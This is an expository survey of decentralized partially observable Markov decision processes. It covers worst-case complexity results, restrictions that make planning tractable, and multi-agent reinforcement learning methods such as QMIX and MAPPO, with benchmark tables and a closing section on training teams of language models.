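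If later rewards count for less, a planner can still come as close to the optimum as desired. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 10 in either direction. The rewards after the first 44 steps then add or subtract less than 1 in total, so a planner can ignore them and lose little value. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes an algorithm that gets within any chosen distance ε of the optimum using finite time and memory. This is consistent with undecidability, because if the optimal value is exactly K, ever closer approximations may never reveal whether it reaches K or falls just short. The algorithm can also still take far too long to run, since planning 44 steps ahead is itself a hard Dec-POMDP.

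### Teams that compete

An opposing team makes the problem at least as hard, and probably harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of k agents and ask whether the first has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For k ≥ 2, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time if it can also get instant answers to questions in NP.

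The problem belongs to this class because the machine can guess the first team's policies and then write out an exponentially large model in which those policies are fixed and each state contains the full history. In that model, the second team only has to choose an action for each observation, and deciding whether it can spoil the first team's reward is a problem in NP.

For the lower bound, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a harder tiling puzzle, in which the goal is to find a tiling whose last row can't be the first row of any other tiling. The first team has to know such a tiling, and the second team can defeat it by producing a tiling that starts with that last row. Each team needs two members who can't talk, because a lone member would know all of the team's squares and could fake a tiling. The proof therefore doesn't establish how hard the problem is when a team has only one member.

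A team might also reasonably ignore opponents who would ruin themselves just to hurt it. Allen requires the first team to do well only when the second team also has a positive expected reward. The problem is still complete for NEXP^NP, now for teams of any size. Nobody has proved that NEXP^NP is larger than NEXP. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because NEXP^NP and NEXP would be equal if P equalled NP.

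### Hard cases and typical ones

All of these theorems are about the worst case. They show that any fast algorithm must fail on some Dec-POMDPs, but not how often such cases arise in practice. In the proof's Dec-MDPs, agents must answer elaborate questions about tiles, and a real team of robots may never face anything similar.

A large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard either. In the broadcast-channel problem, with two actions and two observations per agent, each agent has 2^(2²⁰⁰⁰ − 1) policies over 2,000 steps, yet the optimal value is known. The optimal value of the tiger problem is still unknown at 20 steps. Sinha and colleagues used the size of the policy space as a measure of difficulty when choosing their test problems. That size may indicate how much work a brute-force search would take, but not how well better solvers will do. They also observe that FB-HSVI,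 the solver based on occupancy states, gives near-optimal policies for small problems but is hard to run on large ones with long horizons.

Limits on how the agents affect one another can lower the worst-case complexity, but only if they are strict. Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* showed that several models with only slightly looser limits are NEXP-complete.

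## Restrictions and approximations that make the problem easier

The tiling proof needs two agents who each remember a long address, and a process that compares the addresses while storing almost none of their digits. Restricting the model so that this comparison is impossible lowers the worst-case complexity. A planner can also keep the model unchanged and search only among simple policies, but this may exclude the best one.

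### Agents linked only by the reward

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, classified Dec-POMDPs by how closely the agents' situations are linked. In their main example, two rovers try to meet on a grid. Each has a local state, its own position, so the full state is s = (s₁, s₂). Transitions are independent if

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂),

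which means that neither rover affects where the other ends up. Observations are independent if what each rover observes depends only on its own local state and action. An obstacle that both rovers can push would make the transitions dependent. A flashlight that changes what the other rover can see would make the observations dependent.

If the model is also a Dec-MDP, each agent always knows its own local state and needs to remember only that state and the time. In a general Dec-POMDP, an agent benefits from remembering old observations because they are evidence about what the other agents have seen. But if the rovers start from known positions, the first rover's past positions carry no information about the second's. On a five-by-five grid over ten steps, a local policy is therefore a table of at most 250 actions, whereas a policy tree that branched on all 25 positions at every step would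 have about 4 trillion nodes.

The tiling examination fails here because no part of the state can depend on both agents' addresses, so the process can't check digit by digit whether two squares are neighbours. The reward can still compare the two local states, but for the largest board discussed earlier, a local state that held a whole address would need 2²⁰⁰ possible values. A nondeterministic machine can guess the short tables and check them in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because the best table for one rover can still depend on the other's entire table.

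Allen and Zilberstein credit this result to Goldman and Zilberstein and to Becker and co-authors, who published the Coverage Set algorithm, an exact algorithm for such problems, in 2003. It handles rewards that don't simply add up. For example, two rovers that run the same experiment may waste effort, or they may get better data by running it at different times of day.

Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem is still easier than NEXP when the agents' combined observations don't reveal the state. The problem is PSPACE-hard, since a POMDP is the case in which only one agent has anything to do.

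### Teams with a goal

Many teams only need to reach a goal, such as a meeting place. In Goldman and Zilberstein's version, every action reduces the team's reward, and the team gets a bonus if it ends in a goal state. This restriction alone leaves the problem NEXP-complete, because one can add a goal state to the tiling Dec-MDP that the agents reach only if they pass the test.

Suppose that transitions and observations are also independent, there is a single goal, and every action carries the same penalty except waiting at the goal, which carries none. Goldman and Zilberstein argue that the problem is then P-complete, because each rover can plan its own quickest route. Their argument relies on the quickest route also being the most reliable, which isn't always true. For example, a rover might have ten steps to reach the lander and a choice between a safe road that takes eight and a shortcut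 that takes two but traps the rover half the time. On average, the rover is penalised for six steps on the shortcut and eight on the safe road. The safe road is still better if the bonus is large and the other rover is likely to arrive, but the shortcut is better if the other rover probably won't arrive, so each rover's best plan again depends on the other's. This difficulty doesn't arise if all moves are equally likely to fail and a failed move leaves the rover where it was.

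With several possible meeting places, the planner can compute a pair of routes to each and keep the best pair. This is optimal only if neither rover would ever gain by changing its destination on the way. A rover that falls behind might gain by switching, even though it can't tell the other rover.

### Small links that restore the difficulty

Allen and Zilberstein compared several kinds of independence:

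| What is independent in the Dec-MDP | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |
| Transitions and observations, but not rewards | NP-complete |
| Rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Everything, except that one agent's past actions can change the results of another's | NEXP-complete |
| Everything, except that one agent can change which actions another has available | NEXP-complete |

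The last two rows cover common situations. One robot may be unable to finish a task until another has done the preparation. Two people may otherwise ignore each other but share a single rowboat, so if one takes it across a stream, the other no longer can.

Allen and Zilberstein proved that these cases are hard by adapting the tiling problem so that the process records each agent's answers in the other agent's state. Each agent's reward then depends only on its own state and action, but that state depends on what the other agent did. Separate rewards therefore don't make the problem easier if the agents can still affect each other in other ways.

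The difficulty also depends on the number of links. The proof for robots that prepare tasks for each other uses a number of links proportional to the number of states. If the number of links grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the problem is in NP. Allen and Zilberstein base this result on the Coverage Set algorithm, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of links. If each link doubled the work, ten links would multiply it by about 1,000, and 1,000 links by about 10³⁰¹. A plan with a few hand-overs may therefore be manageable even when a plan with a hand-over at every step is not.

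### Agents who know what their predecessors knew

Another approach allows agents to affect each other but restricts the information structure, which is control theorists' term for who knows what and when. It treats each agent at each step as a separate decision maker. The structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one decision maker influences another, the later one knows everything the earlier one knew. In a strictly quasi-classical structure, the later one also knows what the earlier one did.

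If all agents learn each other's observations and actions one step late, an agent's action can affect what the others see at the next step, but by then they know everything the agent knew when it acted. With a two-step delay, they would see the effects of the action before they learned the information behind it. The same gap exists in Witsenhausen's counterexample, where it gives the first controller a reason to signal to the second. The tiling proof also depends on agents lacking each other's information, since neither agent ever learns the other's full address.

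Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, used this property to simplify the coordinator's problem. A coordinator's belief usually depends on earlier prescriptions, so a planner working backwards has to consider every prescription that might have come before. Liu and colleagues proved that in a strictly quasi-classical structure, under some further conditions, the belief depends only on the common information.

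Their agents can also pay to share extra information, and this can destroy the quasi-classical structure. An agent might share an action that previously had no influence on anyone, for example, without sharing the reasons for it. Liu and colleagues therefore impose four conditions:

- Different beliefs about the state must lead to clearly different probabilities for the joint observations. The planner can then ignore old common information with little loss.
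- Agents must decide what to share using only common information, although they can share private information.
- Agents must not use or share past actions that had no effect on the state.
- If one leaves out any single agent, the others' observations must still distinguish between different beliefs about the state.

Dropping the second or third condition makes finding an optimal joint policy NP-hard, and dropping the fourth makes it PSPACE-hard to find a policy sufficiently close to optimal. The planner also needs an efficient way to choose the best prescriptions for a single step, a problem that is NP-hard in general.

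If all of this holds, the algorithm can get within any fixed distance of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of sharing. A typical quasi-polynomial function is n to the power log₂ n, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. That is far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still far too many steps for any computer.

Liu and colleagues also tested a learning version on small problems, with a one-step delay and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. These are the average results over ten steps, after subtracting the cost of communication:

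| Cost of each extra item shared | Tiger | Three-by-three grid |
|---|---|---|
| No extra sharing | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Free, with everything shared | 3.87 | 0.15 |

The agents usually did better when the penalty for sharing was smaller. The result on the grid with no penalty must reflect a failure of learning, because agents can always ignore extra information, so having it can't make them worse off under an optimal policy.

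### When only the start is uncertain

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers teams whose actions and observations involve no chance, so the only uncertainty is about the first state. This fits some high-level planning for robots, such as finding a route when some roads may be blocked.

The paper gives no complexity class, but a short argument shows that the problem is NP-complete for horizons no longer than the number of states. Under a deterministic joint policy, each possible first state leads to exactly one sequence of states and observations. With 1,000 first states and 20 steps, each agent can therefore encounter at most 20,000 local histories. A nondeterministic machine can guess an action for each history and add up the rewards, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-hard because it includes the simple two-person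 problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in which the only random event comes at the start. The tiling proof does not apply here because it draws the addresses one random digit at a time, and putting both addresses in the first state would require an exponential number of states.

A method by You and colleagues starts with policies that assume the other agents can see the state, then improves one agent's policy at a time until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a deterministic POMDP, in which the number of states it considers possible can never grow. Specialised solvers can take advantage of this.

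In the largest road problem, two robots cross a five-by-five grid with 14 roads that may be blocked. A robot discovers whether a road is open only when it reaches one end, but it can also learn from seeing the other robot turn back. The problem has 16,384 possible initial states and more than 10 million states in all. The method achieved an average reward of 873 in about 28 minutes, compared with 531 in 69 minutes for an earlier method that also improves one agent at a time. On a three-by-three grid with five uncertain roads, another earlier method did slightly better, with 918 against 913, but took 24 seconds instead of two. Multi-agent A* ran out of memory on this grid even with a horizon of ten steps.

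### Counting interchangeable agents

Large teams often contain many identical agents. Karabulut and Braun divide the agents into groups whose members have the same possible actions and observations. Within a group, swapping two agents' actions or observations must not affect the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities or the reward.

In one example, 12 interchangeable agents can each take action a or b. There are 495 ways for eight agents to choose a and four to choose b, but all have the same effect, so the model needs to store only the counts.

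The same idea works for policies. With two possible observations, each agent has eight policies over two steps. Listing a policy for each of the 12 agents gives 8¹², or about 68.7 billion, joint policies. Counting how many agents use each policy reduces this to 50,388 possibilities.

An earlier method counted actions and observations instead, which shrank the model but increased the number of policies. Among 12 agents, anywhere from none to all 12 might make the first of the two possible observations, so a group policy had to cover 13 cases instead of two. In this example, there would have been about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ possible policies.

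If the number of groups, the horizon, and each agent's actions and observations are fixed, the computation the new method needs grows polynomially with the number of agents. This makes it suitable for large swarms, and Karabulut and Braun suggest nanoscale medical systems as an application. But the computation still grows quickly with the horizon. With a third step, the 12 agents would have 128 policies each and about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ possible counts. Counting also helps little with small teams. For two agents in the three-step tiger problem, it only halves the number of joint policies.

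### Policies with a fixed memory

A planner who can't restrict the model can restrict the agents' memory instead. Each agent then has a small, fixed set of memory states. At each step, the agent applies a rule to its latest observation and current memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. The length of a policy then grows in proportion to the horizon. The policy's value is also easy to compute, because the world and the agents' memories together form a Markov process.

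The best policy with a fixed memory may be worse than the best policy overall. Finding the best fixed-memory policy is still NP-hard, because the two-person problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis is NP-hard and requires no memory. Many planners therefore improve one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, as You and colleagues do. This approach can get stuck at a local optimum, a Nash equilibrium that is not the best joint policy.

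The two rescuers show how this happens. With a penalty of 20 for splitting up, the team earns −0.4 on average if both follow their signals. The average falls to −7 if one rescuer instead always takes the same door, and to −13.6 if one goes against its signal. Neither rescuer can raise the average alone, but they would raise it to 0 if they both switched to an agreed door.

Sinha and colleagues try to avoid poor local optima with an algorithm called risk-seeking conservative policy iteration:

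1. Start with a random rule for every agent at every step.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each agent, find the best rule for that step while holding everything else fixed.
3. Move only part of the way towards that rule, so that the agent keeps trying other actions.
4. Repeat, at first giving extra weight to high rewards and then gradually returning to the ordinary average.

The extra weight comes from replacing the average of a random reward X with (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where a larger λ means more optimism. In Sinha and colleagues' example, two agents each choose a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b and −10 if they differ. If the second agent currently chooses a 90 per cent of the time, the first expects 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, so it chooses a and the team gets stuck earning 2. With λ = 1, the formula gives about 1.9 for a and 3.7 for b, so the first agent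 chooses b, the second follows, and they earn 6.

However, optimism doesn't always help. The rescuers have a 64 per cent chance of earning 10 if they follow their signals, but only a 50 per cent chance if they agree on a door. Giving extra weight to high rewards therefore favours following the signals, even when the penalty is 20.

The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the model and of the agents' memories. Its guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since it only ensures that no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step. An agent might still gain by changing its rules at two steps together. For example, it might benefit from storing a sound and later acting on that memory, but gain nothing from making only one of those changes.

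Sinha and colleagues ran the algorithm from five random starting points and reported the best result. The table compares their values for 100 steps with the best earlier results.

| Problem | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 | 170.91 |
| Box pushing | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 | 2,433.51 |
| Mars rovers | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | – | 249.92 |

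The algorithm found better policies than earlier solvers for the Mars rovers and nearly matched them for box pushing. In both problems, agents that react only to their latest observation already do well, so agents don't necessarily need much memory even when a problem has many states and observations. Combining optimism with gradual changes was essential for box pushing. Without either, the value over 100 steps was only 753.

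Sinha and colleagues conclude that more memory improves performance, but some of the differences must come from the search. An agent with two memory states can ignore one of them, so the best policy for the Mars rovers can't get worse when they gain a second state. A lack of memory also explains little of the tiger result. Two memory states are enough to repeat the three-step tree, because an agent only has to store the first sound until it hears the second. Repeating the tree for 100 steps would earn 169.30, compared with 120.30 for the policy that the algorithm found.

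Over 20 steps of the tiger problem, the algorithm reached a value of 31.58 with three memory states, which beats the 30.37 that Peralez and colleagues found with longer histories. But a team could get 20.76 + 12.22 = 32.98 by using the three-step tree four times and then an optimal eight-step policy. The tree is symmetric between left and right, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door when the eight-step policy begins.

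## Centralised training with decentralised execution

Exact planners need a full model that specifies every transition and observation probability. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, which is often all that engineers have. It runs the agents in the simulator many times and adjusts their policies so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), one program trains all the agents' policies together, using any information the simulator can provide. Each agent then runs its own policy on its local history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to Dec-POMDP planning and, before that, to team theory. Nobody has formally defined CTDE, so he treats any information the agents lack at run time as centralised. This can include the true state, the other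 agents' observations and actions, their policies, and the parameters of a shared neural network.

| | What the learner can use in training | What an agent's action can depend on at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully central | everything | the joint history |
| CTDE | everything | its local history |
| Fully separate | each agent's local history and the reward | its local history |

Fully centralised learning treats the team as a single agent. It needs free communication at run time, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions.

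In fully separate learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and an action that worked well earlier may work badly now. But Amato points out that separate learning is the only option if the agents have no shared training phase.

Agents can coordinate poorly if they are trained to imitate their parts of a central policy. Suppose a centre sends both rescuers to the door that their signals agree on, or to the left door if the signals disagree. It always sends a rescuer with the signal "left" to the left door, and sends one with the signal "right" to the right door 68 per cent of the time. If each rescuer copies the centre's most frequent choice for its signal, both follow their own signals and may go to different doors. With a penalty of 20 for splitting up, they would do better to agree on a door beforehand.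 CTDE methods avoid this problem by training the local policies directly.

### A critic that sees more than the actors

Actor-critic methods train an actor for each agent and a critic. Agent i's actor is its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), usually a neural network with parameters ψᵢ. The critic Q(h, a) estimates the total reward the team will earn from joint history h if it takes joint action a now and follows its current policies afterwards. The critic is central because it takes every agent's history and action as input, but it evaluates the decentralised policies, not what a central controller could achieve.

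If J is the team's expected total reward, the gradient for agent i is

∇J = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ψᵢ and E averages over the joint histories and actions that occur under the current policies. The second factor is the change in parameters that makes action aᵢ more likely after local history hᵢ. The first factor says how strongly to make that change. Only the first factor needs central information, so engineers can discard the critic after training.

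Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents act in the simulator, each choosing from its own policy.
2. The critic moves its estimate Q(h, a) towards r + γQ(h′, a′), the reward just received plus its discounted estimate for the next step.
3. Each actor changes its parameters in the direction of the gradient.

Most methods replace Q(h, a) with the advantage Q(h, a) − V(h), where V(h) is the expected reward from h before the agents choose. Subtracting V(h) makes the gradient estimates less noisy. It doesn't change their average, because an agent's action probabilities always add up to one, so a constant weight on all of them cancels out.

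Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a method from 2018, subtracts a different quantity for each agent:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ. This compares what the agent did with what it would have done on average while the others' actions stayed the same, so it helps to separate the agent's contribution from theirs.

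### What a central critic improves

Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 2, the second rescuer follows its signal, and the first has the signal "left". A critic that sees both signals gives these values:

| Second rescuer's signal | Probability | First goes left | First goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.68 | 8.82 | −2 |
| Right | 0.32 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.36 | −1.36 |

The first rescuer can't see the second's signal, so its policy can only respond to the averages. A local critic, which receives only the first rescuer's signal and action, would learn 5.36 and −1.36 directly. Both critics therefore move the policy in the same direction on average.

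Lyu and co-authors compared central and local critics in detail. Central critics had become popular without enough theoretical or empirical analysis, according to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Northeastern University's notice of their paper. Amato writes that they showed the two kinds of critic are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. In experiments the two often perform about equally well, and the central critic is sometimes worse.

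In practice, central and local critics differ in how noisy they make the updates and how quickly they go out of date. With a central critic, the first rescuer's update for going left sometimes uses 8.82 and sometimes −2, while a local critic that has finished learning always uses 5.36. But if the second rescuer switches to always going right, going left becomes worth −2 to the first, and the local critic has to relearn its estimate. The central critic's table remains correct because it already lists that combination of actions. In problems with more steps, the central critic also has to relearn, because its values depend on what the agents do later. Central critics also become harder to train as the number of agents grows, because they must account for more histories and actions.

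With suitable assumptions about exploration and learning rates, actors trained with a central critic converge to a local optimum, which may not be the best joint policy. In 2024 Amato knew of no method that learns a globally optimal joint policy for Dec-POMDPs without a model, and the complexity results limit what any such method could achieve.

### Why the state alone misleads the critic

Some early methods gave the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories. They could do this because the simulator knows the state and the critic doesn't have to run after training. Lyu et al. showed that such a critic is biased when the agents see the state imperfectly.

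In the tiger problem, suppose both agents follow the best three-step tree. Their expected reward at the third step depends heavily on what they have heard:

| What the agents have heard | Expected reward at the third step |
|---|---|
| All four sounds from the left | 19.9 |
| One sound from each side, for both agents | −2 |
| Two from the left for one agent, two from the right for the other | −100 |

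A critic whose only input is the tiger's position outputs 9.19 in every case, which is the average over all histories. Its estimate doesn't rise after the agents hear consistent sounds, even though they are then better off, so it assigns no credit to listening.

Amato concludes that agents with such a critic would guess which door to open. That doesn't quite follow from the usual rewards, since opening an agreed door at random loses 15 on average and listening loses only 2. But if the penalty when both open the tiger's door were 20 instead of 50, opening an agreed door at random would average 0, and the critic would give it a higher value than listening. The three-step tree would still earn about 5.2.

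A critic given both the state and the histories avoids the bias, because averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value for each joint history. Such critics often perform best, though nobody has fully explained why. Critics given only the state can still do well if the agents' observations nearly reveal it, as in a popular set of test problems based on the game StarCraft.

### Building the team's value from individual values

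Value-based methods have no separate actor. Each agent learns a number Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every action and picks the action with the highest number. For this to work in a team, the agents' separate choices must make up the best joint action:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. Son and co-authors named this condition "individual-global-max" in 2019.

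Value decomposition networks (VDN), introduced in 2017, meet the condition by adding up the individual values:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

QMIX, from 2018, allows any monotonic function f instead of a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

QMIX combines the agents' individual values into a team value using a function f, a neural network with no negative weights. A rise in one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's value, so the team does best, according to f, when each agent picks its own best action. The weights can depend on the true state during training, and the agents don't need f at run time.

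Both methods train the individual values through the team's value, by moving its estimate for the current step closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. This requires finding the best joint action at the next step. Since each agent's best action can be found separately, the search for ten agents with five actions each compares 50 values instead of 9.8 million.

### A table that monotonic mixing cannot represent

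Suppose a plant has two operators and two failed pumps, and needs one of the pumps to work. Repairing the first pump costs 10 and repairing the second costs 12. If neither operator makes a repair, the plant loses 100.

| | Second operator waits | Second operator repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **First operator waits** | −100 | −12 |
| **First operator repairs** | −10 | −22 |

The first operator should repair if the second waits, and wait if the second repairs. Monotonic mixing can't represent this, because it requires the first operator to rank its two actions in the same order whatever the second does.

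A learner that tries all four combinations equally often and minimises the squared error ends up with these estimates:

| Who repairs | True reward | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −100 | −75 | −100 |
| First only | −10 | −35 | −14.7 |
| Second only | −12 | −37 | −14.7 |
| Both | −22 | 3 | −14.7 |

The large loss when neither operator repairs has the most influence on both fits, so each operator gives "repair" a higher individual value than "wait". Both then repair, and the team gets −22 instead of −10.

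The example is a numerical version of one in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that monotonic mixing can't represent the best joint action when one repair is enough, but its proof shows only that monotonic mixing can't fit the whole table. If the first operator ranks "repair" higher and the second ranks "wait" higher, a monotonic function can pick the best joint action, although it then gets the two rewards in the top row badly wrong. This becomes the best fit if errors in the top row count only 1 per cent as much as errors elsewhere. A later version of QMIX weights errors in this way to fit promising joint actions more accurately than poor ones.

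QPLEX, introduced in 2021, can represent any team value that meets the individual-global-max condition, including this table. Amato notes that its usual implementation loses some of this generality in partially observable problems, because it bases part of the calculation on the state instead of the joint history.

### Which methods are in use now

By the end of 2024, QPLEX and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) had largely replaced COMA and MADDPG, the methods that had made central critics popular. MAPPO, published in 2022, combines a central critic with a limit on how far each update can change a policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one and A is its advantage, MAPPO maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 50 per cent, raising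 its probability above 55 per cent does not increase the objective further until the agents have collected new data.

In 2026 researchers still use MAPPO, QMIX and VDN as standard baselines for agents with a few actions each. Language models have too many possible actions for value-based methods, so researchers train them with actor-critic methods or policy gradients that need no critic.

### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

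Bhustali and colleagues measured how much reward decentralised agents lose in a problem small enough that a near-optimal central policy can be computed. The system has four components, each with its own agent, and works as long as at least k of them work, so every component is essential when k = 4 and any three can fail when k = 1.

Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it, but inspections can be wrong. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections cost between 3 and 8, and sending anyone out adds 4. System failure carries a penalty of 750. The discount factor is 0.8.

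Each algorithm was trained ten times, and the best policy from each run was kept. The table shows how much more the best of these ten policies cost than the near-optimal central policy.

| Method | Critic or value function | Sees at run time | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | central | everything | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| DCMAC | central | everything | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
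| IACC | central | own component | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO | central | own component | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | monotonic mix | own component | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | sum | own component | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| IPPO | local | own component | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| IAC | local | own component | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Best fixed schedule | – | – | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

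DDQN chooses all four actions jointly. DCMAC sees everything but chooses each component's action separately. IACC is the basic central-critic method, IAC is its counterpart with local critics, and IPPO is MAPPO with local critics. (Bhustali and colleagues class IPPO as fully separate learning, while Amato counts it as CTDE if the agents share a network during training, as they do here.)

Decentralised agents perform almost as well as the central policy when every component is essential, because each agent should then maintain its own component. With more redundancy, the agents have to coordinate who makes the repairs, and the gap grows. The paper's average gap of 10.3 per cent for k = 1 includes DCMAC. Without DCMAC, it is about 10.9 per cent.

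A lack of information at run time can't explain all of this loss. DCMAC has information on every component and still loses 6.8 per cent, slightly more than IACC, whose agents see only their own components. The best IACC policy uses no inspections. The agents for the two components that are cheapest to repair each make a repair every five steps, at different times, and the other two agents do nothing. Since this decentralised policy is within 6.3 per cent of the central one, a lack of information can account for at most 6.3 points of the 10.9-point average gap. The rest must come from learning or from limits on what the methods can represent.

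The central benchmark for k = 1 may not be optimal. The solver ran out of time after 48 hours with a policy that cost 50.41 and a lower bound of 43.67, so the true gap to the central optimum could be larger. Training can also be unreliable, which the table does not show. The worst of the ten IACC runs cost 16 per cent more than the central policy, and the worst MAPPO run cost 30 per cent more. Two of the IAC runs cost more than four times as much as the central policy.

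The results for critics are mixed too. MAPPO does better than IPPO for k = 1 but worse for k = 2, as one might expect if central and local critics give the same gradient on average. IACC does much better than IAC for k = 1, so the choice of critic can still matter in practice.

### How learners get stuck without any hidden information

Bhustali and colleagues also tested the algorithms on the Climb Game, in which two agents choose among three actions and there is nothing to observe.

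| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. For the first agent, A averages −6.3, B averages −7.7 and C averages 3.7, so it learns to play C. The second agent's best reply to C is B, for a reward of 6. The first agent's best reply to B is also B, which raises the reward to 7. The agents stay there, because either would get −30 by switching to A alone.

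A central critic can learn that both playing A is worth 11, but each actor's gradient still averages over what the other agent currently does. In 30 runs per algorithm, the fully central learners always reached 11. The actor-critic methods that chose each agent's action separately mostly ended at 7, and VDN reached 6 at best. A few QMIX runs reached 11, apparently by luck. The difficulty here is entirely in training, since agents acting separately would also get 11 if both were told to play A.

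### Training teams of language models

Researchers have begun to treat teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. Each agent's local history is the text in its context window, and an action is an entire response, including any messages to other agents. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible responses of 160 tokens, far too many to assign each a value.

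Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, start from an actor-critic method with a central critic. They argue that actors and critics have trouble working out the state of a task and a partner's intentions from long transcripts, so they add a small network, the belief encoder, that keeps a running summary for each agent. At each turn, it works as follows:

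1. The encoder receives a structured list of what the agent has seen and heard, together with its own memory from the previous turn.
2. It produces a summary cᵢ, which goes to the agent's language model along with the transcript. The policy is then πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, cᵢ).
3. During training, it also predicts hidden facts about the task and the type of action that the partner will take. After the episode, a program checks these predictions against the simulator's records, and the encoder learns from its errors.
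4. The central critic estimates the team's value from all the summaries, V(c₁, …, cₙ), and the actors learn from the advantage r + γV(c′) − V(c).

At run time, each agent keeps its language model and encoder. It no longer needs the critic, the predictions or the simulator's records, so the policies are still decentralised.

Chen and colleagues tested pairs of agents on six tasks. In two Minecraft tasks, the agents see different parts of a map and must gather resources or build a bridge. In two search tasks, the agents have different sources. In two tool tasks, one agent can only look up information and the other can only make changes. All the agents start from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. The scores are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

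| Task | Test cases | Untrained | One trained agent | Central critic | Central critic and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 7 | 0.0 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 3 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching in two languages | 30 | 45.0 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Searching text and tables | 15 | 11.3 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Using a phone | 15 | 33.3 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
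| Editing files | 13 | 53.8 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The belief encoder improved the average score on every task, with the largest gain on the phone task, where each agent must track which facts the other still needs. Splitting the work did not always help by itself. Without the encoder, a trained pair did worse than one trained agent at editing files, because one agent had to find each file path and report it before the other could act. Pairs that followed a fixed workflow without training scored 25.3 or 4.6 on that task.

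These tests are small, with only three maps for the bridge task, and the two-language result is too close to that of a single agent to show a clear benefit. The encoder also gets a hand-designed structured input and extra training labels that the ordinary central-critic method lacks. Chen and colleagues removed each kind of label separately, which gave intermediate scores, but did not remove both together. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the input.

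Many tasks for language models, such as writing, have no obvious formula for the reward. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has a person or another model compare two attempts by a team. If the attempts have hidden rewards R and R′, the first has an assumed probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R′ − R)) of winning. The training program can estimate the rewards from many such comparisons and then improve the policies. It needs no critic, since it can sample several attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average.

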